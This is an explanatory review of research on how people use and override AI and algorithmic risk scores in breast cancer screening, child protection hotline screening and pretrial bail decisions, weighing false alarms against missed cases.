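With the AI as second reader, about 124 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers were flagged for possible recall, compared with 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, 31 and 21 remained. Arbitration is meant to remove false alarms, but it also removed most of the chances the AI had offered to find cancers early.

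Arbitrators see only cases that a reader has flagged for recall. Like a reviewer who checks only a machine's flags, they can dismiss a cancer that was flagged but cannot catch one that wasn't. Only about one in 15 of the cases they judged was a cancer, and the signs were faint. The original programme had cleared these women years earlier, and the arbitrators were looking at the same images with much the same training. They often had earlier mammograms too, which the AI does not analyse. These were available for three-quarters of the cancers on which they overruled the AI, compared with half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Warren and colleagues suggest that the arbitrators may have cleared some of these women because nothing seemed to have changed between the two scans.

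The AI's output gave them little reason to reconsider. It drew boxes around suspicious areas but showed no scores, so a box that barely crossed the threshold looked the same as one with a very high score.

### Were the arbitrators wrong?

The AI had recalled 93 women with cancer whom the arbitrators then cleared. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of them, which allowed Warren and colleagues to check the AI's boxes:

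| What the AI had marked | Women |
| --- | --- |
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other places as well | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| The wrong place | 36 |

In those 36 cases, an arbitrator who saw healthy tissue inside the AI's box was right about that tissue. The woman had cancer, or would soon have it, but the AI had not marked where. Further tests after a recall might have found it anyway, but the study can't show how often. The clearest failures of arbitration are the 24 cases in which the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.

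The same problem affects claims about what the AI can detect by itself. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same system, tested on 115,973 women, flagged 25 per cent of interval cancers. It marked the precise spot in 58 per cent of those, or about one in seven of all interval cancers. It also flagged almost 6 per cent of the women without cancer, so it would have flagged a few of the women who later developed interval cancers by chance. Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader with the AI would raise cancer detection by 17.7 per cent before arbitration. In the other study, after people had arbitrated the cases, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 with the AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

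The arbitrators also removed many false alarms, overruling the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had recalled a woman without cancer. That is about 25 false alarms removed for each of the 93 cancers lost, and almost twice as many if we count only the cancers that the AI had marked correctly. By the cost rule, this was worthwhile if a missed cancer is less than 25 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Many people would say it is worse than that. But many of these cancers were found at the next screening round without having caused symptoms. For those women the harm was a delay, and nobody measured how it affected their treatment.

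Distrust of the AI only partly explains the missed cancers, because the arbitrators also missed cancers without it. In the human arm, they cleared about 26 of the 352 women whose cancers the clinics had found at the time. Some of the paperwork did not show where the original reader had seen something, which probably made their job harder. But even with complete paperwork, two competent panels can disagree about a faint sign, so each extra check adds another chance that a woman with cancer will be sent home.

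Warren and colleagues propose several remedies, such as showing a confidence value for each box, training the AI to use earlier mammograms and telling readers how past cases turned out. They also mention sending the cases the AI is most confident about straight to recall. That would prevent arbitration from dismissing some cancers, but every false alarm in that group would also lead to a recall.

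### Second readers who follow an AI

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied how readers treat an opinion from a machine. In Strasbourg, four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw marks made by a first reader, either one of five other radiologists or a commercial AI whose maker employs one of the researchers. They could keep, delete or add marks, and their decision was final. For half the cases, they knew whether the first reader was a person or the AI.

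Second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion if it came from the AI rather than a colleague. Most of these corrections removed false alarms. But the readers also dismissed 13 correct marks from the AI, and none from a colleague.

| First reader | Sensitivity alone | With second reader | Specificity alone | With second reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
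| Radiologist (average) | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

Second readers mostly found more cancers when they followed a colleague but mostly cleared false alarms when they followed the AI, even though the AI alone had missed about as many cancers as the average colleague. One possible reason is that the AI produced so many false marks that dealing with them took up the readers' attention. The readers had also read a one-page summary of the AI's performance and usual mistakes, so they had reason to expect false alarms. The comparison is rough because another table in the paper implies that the first readers as a group raised more false alarms than these figures suggest.

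In six of the 13 cases where a cancer was lost, the second reader did not know that the marks came from the AI, so prejudice against machines is unlikely to explain all the losses. Something about the marks themselves probably mattered, and Sossavi and colleagues mention badly fitting boxes and fatigue from false alerts. Telling readers who had gone first was useful on the whole, since they corrected an error in 19 per cent of cases when they knew, compared with 14 per cent when they did not.

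The readers were also more sceptical of some false marks than of others. They removed 63 per cent of the AI's false marks on large harmless calcium deposits and 46 per cent of those on small ones, but only 21 per cent of those on benign lumps. A reader warned only that the AI over-reports would not know that she needs to be more careful about lumps.

None of these rates will carry over directly to a real programme, because the readers had no earlier mammograms to compare and more than a third of the women had cancer. If the readers behaved the same way in ordinary screening, they would recall 21 per cent of women when reading after the AI and 17 per cent when reading after a colleague, while the London centres recalled about 4 per cent. Because these readers expected to find cancer often, their behaviour is a poor guide to how often a tired reader late in a long list would override a machine.

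### Searching before seeing the marks

Arbitrators and second readers both see the machine's result before they decide. Kunar tested whether people do better if they search the image before seeing the computer's marks. Her participants were students who had learned to recognise a few cancers. Each student searched 1,000 mammograms for each way of showing the marks, and 100 of the 1,000 contained a cancer. The computer marked 60 of the cancers correctly, put the mark in the wrong place for 20 and left 20 unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the normal images.

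In one experiment, students could ask for the marks after searching on their own, but did so on only 34 per cent of images. They missed 32 per cent of the cancers, compared with 26 per cent when the marks were there from the start, but their false alarms fell from 30 to 17 per cent. They were no better at telling cancers from normal tissue, so making the marks optional had much the same effect as raising their threshold for reporting a cancer.

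In the other experiment, the marks always appeared, but only after the student had searched the image and given an answer. The students missed 21 per cent of the cancers, compared with 29 per cent when they saw the marks from the start, and the false alarm rate stayed about the same. Kunar recommends that clinics use this order, which American regulators already require, by default.

The result is weaker than it looks because the improvement came from images on which the mark was in the wrong place. The students spent only about half a second on their second look, so they hardly searched again. Kunar thinks they assumed that the computer had found something they had overlooked. Since they only had to answer "present" or "absent", a student who trusted a misplaced mark scored a correct detection without seeing the cancer. A recall in the London study could also count as correct when the AI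 had marked the wrong place.

When the mark was right, students missed 11 per cent of the marked cancers if they searched first, compared with 6 per cent if the marks were there from the start. Some had already decided that an image was normal and kept to that decision. Kunar suggests sending cases to a third person when a mark contradicts the reader's first answer, although the London results show that a faint cancer can still be missed at that stage.

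Readers who know that a computer will check their work may also search less carefully. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image before the computer's marks appeared than they did without computer help. In her own experiment, any such carelessness did not outweigh the benefit of the computer's help, but her students were searching for cancers that were obvious once they looked directly at them.

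### A prompt for each error

Eisemann and colleagues report on a system that applies the same idea in real clinics. Their study, PRAIM, covered more than 460,000 women between 2021 and 2023. For each scan, radiologists could choose whether to use a viewer made by the German company Vara, some of whose staff took part in the research. The viewer has two functions, each addressing a different type of error.

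One function tags scans as "normal" when the software rates them very unlikely to show cancer. This saves time and gives radiologists a reason to hesitate before recalling a woman over something trivial. The other function, called the safety net, stays hidden while the radiologist reads the scan. If the radiologist dismisses a scan that the software rates as highly suspicious, a warning appears with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist must accept or reject it.

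The software rated 3,959 scans in the AI group as highly suspicious, and the warning appeared for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 warnings, which led to 541 recalls and the detection of 204 cancers, about one in eight of all the cancers found in the group. Of the women recalled this way, 38 per cent had cancer, compared with 14.5 per cent of all those recalled in the group. A few of the 204 cancers would have been found anyway, because another radiologist also read each scan. Nobody yet knows how many women had cancer among the 1,156 whose warnings were rejected, since they would have had no further tests unless the other radiologist was suspicious.

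The tag's effect is harder to judge. The software tagged 154,891 scans in the AI group as normal, and readers who overruled it rarely found cancer. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every seven in the group as a whole. But the software also rated scans in the control group, where radiologists did not see the result. Those radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that would have been tagged normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 where readers could see the tag. With so few cancers, the gap may be due to chance, or to which scans the radiologists chose to read with the viewer. It is also what one would expect if the tag made some readers look less carefully. Readers did spend less time on tagged scans, with a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor a warning.

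After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without it. They recalled about the same number of women, 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group, and recalls 15 per cent lower.

Prompting readers about both errors therefore seems to work, but PRAIM can't prove it. Because radiologists decided when to use the viewer, the two groups of scans differed from the start. The software would have tagged 59 per cent of scans in the AI group as normal, compared with 53 per cent in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this difference and for who read the scans, but radiologists may have had other, unrecorded reasons for their choices.

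### The Swedish trial

The Swedish MASAI trial dealt with that problem by allocating women at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for nearly 106,000 women. Half had standard double reading. For the rest, an AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and marked suspicious areas for them.

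| | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18 per cent. The MASAI trial therefore did not establish the "12 per cent reduction" that appeared in press reports. The gap was about 11 women out of roughly 53,000 in each group. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20 per cent. The upper end of the interval was just below that margin, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse at preventing interval cancers. It may well be better, but that remains unproven.

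The evidence for a rise in sensitivity is stronger, with a p-value of 0.031. But sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers, so it goes up when screening finds more, even if interval cancers do not fall. According to Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the evidence published up to the end of 2025, MASAI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next round. Finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment later. Other women may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that their cancer would never have troubled them, and treatment would only have harmed them. Fewer interval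 cancers were invasive in the AI group (75 against 89), which offers some reassurance, but these numbers are small as well.

Specificity was identical, which is reassuring about false alarms, and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. In the London study, the AI gave a separate opinion that arbitrators could reject. In MASAI, the Swedish study, it helped to decide which scans a second radiologist would read, and the radiologists saw its marks while they read. This difference may partly explain why detection rose in Sweden but hardly changed in London, although the two studies also used different software in different countries.

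### What sets the recall rate

Ciurescu and colleagues report that, with AI, recalls fell by 20 per cent in a Danish programme, rose by 13 per cent in a Spanish one and changed little in MASAI and PRAIM. They conclude that the effect seems to depend on where a programme sets the threshold and how it arbitrates disagreements, not on the algorithm. However, they rate the certainty of the evidence on recall as very low, and the programmes also differed in many other ways.

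Better evidence that the threshold matters comes from cases where one system ran at several settings. In a British programme that Ciurescu and colleagues describe, the AI recalled 48.3 per cent of women at the threshold its maker had set. Local calibration cut this to 13.0 per cent, but a software upgrade on the X-ray machines then roughly tripled it. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at 12 London sites without affecting anyone's care. They had chosen the threshold using scans from 2016, and in 2023 the AI recalled 11.3 per cent of women at one of the two services and 12.3 per cent at the other. After about two weeks they made the threshold stricter, and the rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the first human readers.

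An update to an X-ray machine can shift a screening programme's balance between false positives and false negatives, even if the programme leaves the AI's threshold unchanged. Staff will notice a sharp rise in false positives within days, but extra false negatives may not show up until the interval cancers appear, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

A much larger trial, EDITH, may settle some of this. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 23 November that the £10 million project would involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial will run at 30 sites across the United Kingdom, not just in England as the headline suggests. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* explains that it will test whether most scans need only one specialist instead of two. Sian Taylor-Phillips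 of the University of Warwick, which is co-leading the trial, told LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that the software could flag areas where staff might miss a cancer. She added that her team had tested four AI systems for accuracy and that NHS staff would still make all clinical decisions.

dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer* gives the design. Chance will assign each woman to one of three groups, one with standard double reading and two with AI assistance. In the AI groups, one expert will read a scan if an initial assessment puts the likelihood of cancer as low, and two will read it if the likelihood is high. (dpa-AFX has NHS experts making that initial assessment, though it is presumably the AI's job, as it was in Sweden.) The second reader's time will then go to the scans on which she is most likely to find something.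 If the initial assessment wrongly rates a scan as low-risk, only one person will have a chance to catch the cancer. British women wait three years between screens, so a full count of the interval cancers in that group will take at least that long.

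## Risk scores at a child protection hotline

When someone phones the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to say that a child may be in danger, a call worker recommends whether to investigate the family and a supervisor decides. The county includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people. State law requires it to investigate some reports, such as those of sexual abuse or bodily injury. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege neglect.

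Since August 2016, the worker and supervisor have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates it from hundreds of pieces of data in public records, including the family's past contact with child welfare, criminal justice and mental health services. The county's Department of Human Services says the tool predicts whether a child will later go into foster care (Allegheny County DHS, 2019). The county uses foster care as a proxy for serious danger, which it can't measure directly.

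A false alarm here is an investigation of a family whose child was in no danger. An investigator visits the home and may question teachers and relatives, which affects the whole family, including the child. Grimon and Mills (2025) note in *Better Together?* that this can be intrusive and traumatic. A miss occurs when nobody investigates and the child then comes to harm. Grimon and Mills calculated from Californian records that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

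An agency can investigate only a limited number of families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that Allegheny investigated about 45 per cent of the reports it had a choice about, both before and after it introduced the score. When the number of investigations is fixed, false alarms and misses rise or fall by the same amount. Suppose an agency receives 100 reports, 20 of them about children in real danger, and can investigate 45. If it picks 15 of the 20, it makes 30 false alarms and 5 misses. If it picks 17, it makes 28 false alarms and 3 misses. The agency can't trade one error for the other unless it changes the number of investigations. With that number fixed, a score helps only if it improves the choice of families.

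### Investigation by default

In the tool's first version, one model predicted foster care and another predicted a further report to the hotline. The worker saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the family. This was a cautious choice, and it gave a family with four children more chances of a high score than a family with one.

If any child scored 18 or more for foster care, the report was also labeled "mandatory". The county could still close it, but only with a supervisor's approval, so a worker who thought the score was too high had to persuade a supervisor. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe no such requirement for a worker who thought a low score was wrong and wanted to recommend an investigation.

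The extra burden may be smaller than it sounds, because supervisors review every recommendation anyway (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). But the label means the county will investigate unless someone argues against it.

This fits the county's stated purpose for the tool. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* once described "the singular goal of improving child safety", which puts avoiding misses first. However, the belief that misses are worse would by itself justify only a low threshold. To justify making one kind of override harder, the county also needs a reason to think that workers do more harm when they clear high-scoring families than when they investigate low-scoring ones.

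There was some evidence for this in Douglas County, Colorado, which has a similar tool. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020), which developed the tool, researchers who scored old reports with it found that staff had closed the reports about many of the highest-scoring children and investigated many of the lowest-scoring ones. But this doesn't prove the staff were wrong, since they may have had good reasons that the score did not reflect.

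In Allegheny, the investigation rate among families who qualified for the label rose from 58 per cent before the tool to 71 per cent afterwards. Investigations of low- and moderate-scoring families fell and the total stayed about the same, so the county had shifted its investigations towards higher-scoring families. Workers and supervisors still closed about a third of the reports that carried the label.

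### The faulty scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been feeding wrong data into the tool. They returned zero instead of the correct count, such as the number of earlier contacts with a service, so some workers saw the wrong score. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors as an experiment, but De-Arteaga and colleagues used these to study whether people follow a machine when it is wrong.

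They recalculated the scores from the corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen up to December 2017. They excluded reports that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that involved families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. If workers had followed the score blindly, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not the score was correct.

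| Reports | Share investigated |
| --- | --- |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label displayed | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label displayed by mistake | 57% |

Workers made up for most of the scores that were too low. Among families who should have had the label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the foster care score was more than 12 points too low. Later case openings also suggest that their choices were sound. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

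Workers were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated noticeably fewer families with inflated scores only at the top of the scale. When the label appeared by mistake, they still investigated 57 per cent of the families, compared with 45 per cent overall. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a longer version of the study, used regression and found a slight automation bias when closing the report needed a supervisor's approval. This would be expected if the default discouraged overrides. But every labelled report also had a high score, so the study can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the score.

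The workers may never have noticed that a score was wrong. The fault affected the tool's inputs but not the county's records, which the workers could still open. A worker who read the file and formed her own view would have corrected for the error without knowing about it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and that staff who learn it with a score on the screen may not develop the habit of forming their own view.

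Another problem is that some of the corrected scores included facts that emerged after the call, such as a change in who was thought to have harmed the child. If an investigation uncovered those facts, the family's original score could look too low because the family had been investigated, which would make the workers seem more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the fault itself.

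The investigation rate for families who qualified for the label rose by 13 percentage points when the tool arrived, which is hard to explain if workers investigated these families equally often whether or not the label appeared. Workers may have learned from the tool which kinds of history to look for. Or the families with badly wrong scores may have differed in other ways, such as how alarming the calls about them were. Either way, the study gives good evidence that workers did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they could tell when it was wrong.

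### What the workers knew

The most important thing a worker knows is what the caller has just said, but these scores come mainly from a family's history. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, the tool did not use the new allegation. A child with no history might therefore get a low score despite a clear report of sexual abuse, which the law required the county to investigate. Another child might score 20 because of years of earlier contact, although the new report described nothing that counted as abuse or neglect.

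Workers also know whether another visit is likely to help. In the same county, investigators had visited 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the past year. Those children might have been in danger, but another investigation could add little if the agency was already working with the family. The score predicts only how likely a child is to go into foster care, so the worker has to judge how much an investigation would change.

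*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County. The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past and missed the context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. They did not object to the tool in principle. Their complaints accurately described how such scores work, but people can also use an accurate complaint to excuse a bad decision. To tell whether the caseworkers were right to disregard the scores, researchers needed to know what happened to the children.

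### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran a trial from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five people decide together which reports to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children and randomized, by family, whether the team could see the risk score. The county had no default rule for high scores, and teams were free to ignore the tool, but they wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports whether or not they could see the score.

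The researchers then searched hospital records from across the state for the children's visits, starting 30 days after the report. The first four rows of this table show the average number of visits per child.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent hospital visits | 0.54 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Visits with an injury | 0.17 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 0.08 | −44% | 0.06 |
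| Visits with confirmed maltreatment | 0.01 | −16% | 0.59 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The evidence that seeing the score reduced harm is encouraging but not strong. An index combining six kinds of visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in advance, but not the way they combined them or the measure of the worst 1 per cent. All six moved in the right direction, though one visit can count towards several of them. Grimon and Mills emphasise the 21 per cent fall in injuries, but it could be due to chance.

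Teams that saw the score seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. When a team had seen the score, investigators found an injury on 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent when it had not. The children not investigated by teams that saw the score also came to slightly less harm afterwards. Since the number of investigations was unchanged, this suggests that these teams had fewer false positives and fewer false negatives.

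The teams' notes may help explain how this happened. When teams had the score, they wrote more about siblings and custody, and about what was new or old in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded some uncertainty.

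Grimon and Mills also considered whether a mandatory rule like Allegheny's would have helped. They looked at children with the top score of 20 whom the teams had decided not to investigate. When teams could not see the score, these children later came to more harm than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations. When teams could see it, the gap was only 0.1. A rule forcing teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 would have caught many misses among teams without the score but few among teams with it, and it would have required more investigations. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.07, so the finding is tentative, but it suggests that a default is most useful where workers would otherwise ignore the score.

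### Racial disparities

Black people make up 13.5 per cent of Allegheny's population, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. Carnegie Mellon University research reported by the AP found that the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation in its first years. Workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. Fogliato and colleagues found that the racial gap in workers' actual decisions was much smaller than if the county had followed the algorithm alone.

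Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped to build the tool, compared the county's decisions after the launch with its earlier ones, rather than with those the algorithm would have made alone. They used data from 2010 to 2020. Before the launch, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. Among families with the same score, the gap was 6 points. The tool narrowed the overall gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals from home within three months by about half. Fogliato and colleagues had found no significant change in the gap, but their data covered a shorter period after the launch.

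These findings are compatible. The score flags more Black children, but workers without it had been investigating Black families more often than White families with the same score. A default at the top of the scale makes the county treat those families more alike, which can mean investigating more White families as well as fewer Black ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that among families who qualified for the label, investigations rose for both groups, slightly more for White children. The increase may have protected some White children, but it did nothing for Black families who had been investigated needlessly.

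Rittenhouse and colleagues report that false alarms and misses fell for both groups. Misses fell among high-scoring reports, while false alarms fell among those with low and medium scores. They counted a report as real if the child was later removed from home, so their counts leave out some children in danger whom nobody visited.

The Colorado results are similar but come from only 170 Black children. When teams didn't see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than another child with a similar score. When they saw it, the rates were about the same. But Grimon and Mills estimate that relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated. Showing teams the score seems to have corrected a bias against Black children, and leaving the decision to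 the teams seems to have prevented new biases against Hispanic and low-income children.

### Which errors come to light

Before Allegheny introduced the tool, 63 per cent of its investigations ended without the county opening a case or linking the family to an existing one. Afterwards, 56 per cent did. Some of these investigations were not false alarms. A visit may lead a parent to change, or the investigator may fail to find the danger.

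No such record exists for families whom nobody visited, so researchers need a substitute. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), the first evaluation of Allegheny's tool, treated a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. But a new report depends on somebody noticing and calling. In the Colorado trial, repeat reports from the police were 12.5 per cent lower with the score and those from people in education were 7.6 per cent higher, though either difference could easily be due to chance. Repeat reports alone would not have shown the trial's apparent fall in harm.

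Hospital records are a better test of the score than the agency's own records, because doctors record an injury whether or not the agency investigated. *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020), from Auckland University of Technology, describes a study which found that children whom Allegheny's tool rated as high-risk were much more likely to go to hospital because of injury, abuse or self-harm. The university's researchers led the tool's development. The result shows that the score predicts more than the agency's own behaviour, though it doesn't show that an investigation would have prevented the injuries.

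A clear change in an agency's own findings can still be ambiguous. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) examined risk tools that investigators use later in the process, in 121 American counties. The tools reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by about 1 per cent, mainly among low-risk children. Investigators may have wrongly accused fewer families, or they may have overlooked more abuse.

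Call workers usually don't find out about either kind of error. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had investigated or the ones they had left alone. In such a system, the only feedback a worker ever gets may be a news report of a child's death, which reveals only false negatives.

Focal News, a small Louisville outlet, reported in *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026) that officials had dismissed thousands of reports and that dozens of children with dismissed reports later died or nearly died. Lawmakers are pressing for changes. The figure can't show how many more families the state would have to investigate to prevent one death or near-death. If Kentucky investigates more reports without hiring more investigators, they will have less time for each family.

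A Philadelphia City Council committee drew the opposite lesson from such deaths in its report, *Special Committee on Child Separations in Philadelphia* (2022). In 2017 the city removed 8.5 children per thousand from their homes, three times New York's rate, and the committee saw no evidence that Philadelphia's children were safer. It argued that needless removals overload caseworkers and make them less likely to find the few children in real danger. A comparison between two cities can't prove this, since their families may differ. But false alarms plausibly cause misses when they take caseworkers' time away from children in danger.

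False positives and false negatives have both helped to end other tools. Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026), an investigation by a campaigning newsletter, describes one in Illinois that gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90 per cent chance of death or serious injury. It had not given a high-risk rating to several children whose deaths were widely reported, and the agency's director ended the programme in 2017. A pilot in Los Angeles correctly identified 171 cases but raised 3,829 false alarms, so about 4 per cent of its flags were right. The county decided it could not respond to that many alerts and dropped the tool, but later adopted a different one after a more favourable trial.

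Allegheny's tool has lasted longer. In October 2026, ten years after its launch, the county's DHS still described it as in use. The same newsletter's *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) reported in July that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by the tool had been open since 2022 without public findings. Meanwhile, another part of the federal government was offering states $6 million to try predictive tools in child welfare, including at hotlines.

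## Risk scores in pretrial release

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused person can go home until the trial. The judge may accept a promise to return or set cash bail, an amount the person must deposit with the court before leaving jail. Many judges also see a risk score that, like the hotline scores in Allegheny County, is based mainly on records of the person's past.

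A false positive here means detaining someone who would have come to court and committed no crime. A false negative means releasing someone who then absconds or offends. Nobody finds out that a detention was needless, but if a released defendant commits a serious crime, news reports may name the judge. A judge who wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to detain too many people.

Judges weigh the two errors differently, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, suggests that this explains some of the differences in their leniency. Stricter judges accept more needless detention to release fewer people who will offend, and more lenient judges do the opposite.

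### The trial in Dane County

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) gave the first analysis. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit.

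The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors covering age and criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on six-level scales, and adds a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. The formula also reflects local matters, such as the county's resources and how much misconduct it will tolerate, so it includes a policy choice about how to weigh false positives against false negatives.

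*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. Random assignment, with equal odds, determined whether the judge saw the PSA's ratings and recommendation in each case. The researchers knew the PSA's recommendation even in cases where the judge did not see it.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
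| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and PSA both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail set by the judge | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail recommended by the PSA | 36.5% | 35.3% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when the judge did not see it and 76 per cent when the judge did. But the judge set cash bail for about a quarter of defendants either way, so seeing the PSA affected which defendants got cash bail more than how many. Most overrides were more lenient than the recommendation. When shown the PSA, the judge rejected 48 per cent of its cash bail recommendations and 11 per cent of its signature bond recommendations.

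In this trial, a false positive means cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. That is not always the same as needless detention. Some defendants paid the bail and went home, and others got a signature bond but stayed in jail, for example because immigration authorities had asked the jail to hold them.

### Comparing false alarms that nobody can see

The researchers could count misses directly, since these were defendants who got a signature bond and then missed court or offended. They could not count false alarms, because nobody knows how the defendants who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues got around this by comparing the two groups.

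Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 defendants in each group and the judge gives 750 of them a signature bond.

| | Without the score | With the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, behaved well | 600 | 620 |
| Signature bond, missed court or offended | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

Misses fell by 20. To find the change in false alarms, let N be the number of defendants in a group who would behave well on a signature bond. N is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because defendants were assigned at random. Without the score, 600 of these N people got a signature bond, so the other N − 600 got cash bail needlessly. With the score, 620 got a signature bond, so N − 620 got cash bail needlessly. False alarms therefore also fell by 20, whatever N is.

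The trial shows the difference between two ways of deciding, but not how many errors occur in either, so it can't show what share of the judge's cash bail decisions were unnecessary.

The method needs two assumptions besides random assignment. One is that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. Defendants might behave differently if a judge told them that a computer had rated them as dangerous. The other is that seeing the score in some cases does not affect the judge's decisions in other cases. A judge who learned from the PSA which parts of a criminal record matter might use that knowledge in every case, and the trial would then understate the score's benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible. They also cite an earlier check that found no evidence against it.

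In the invented example, false alarms and misses fell by the same number because the number of signature bonds was fixed, like the number of investigations at the child protection hotline. In Dane County, the share of defendants with cash bail was also almost the same in both groups, so the PSA could help only if the judge chose better whom to release.

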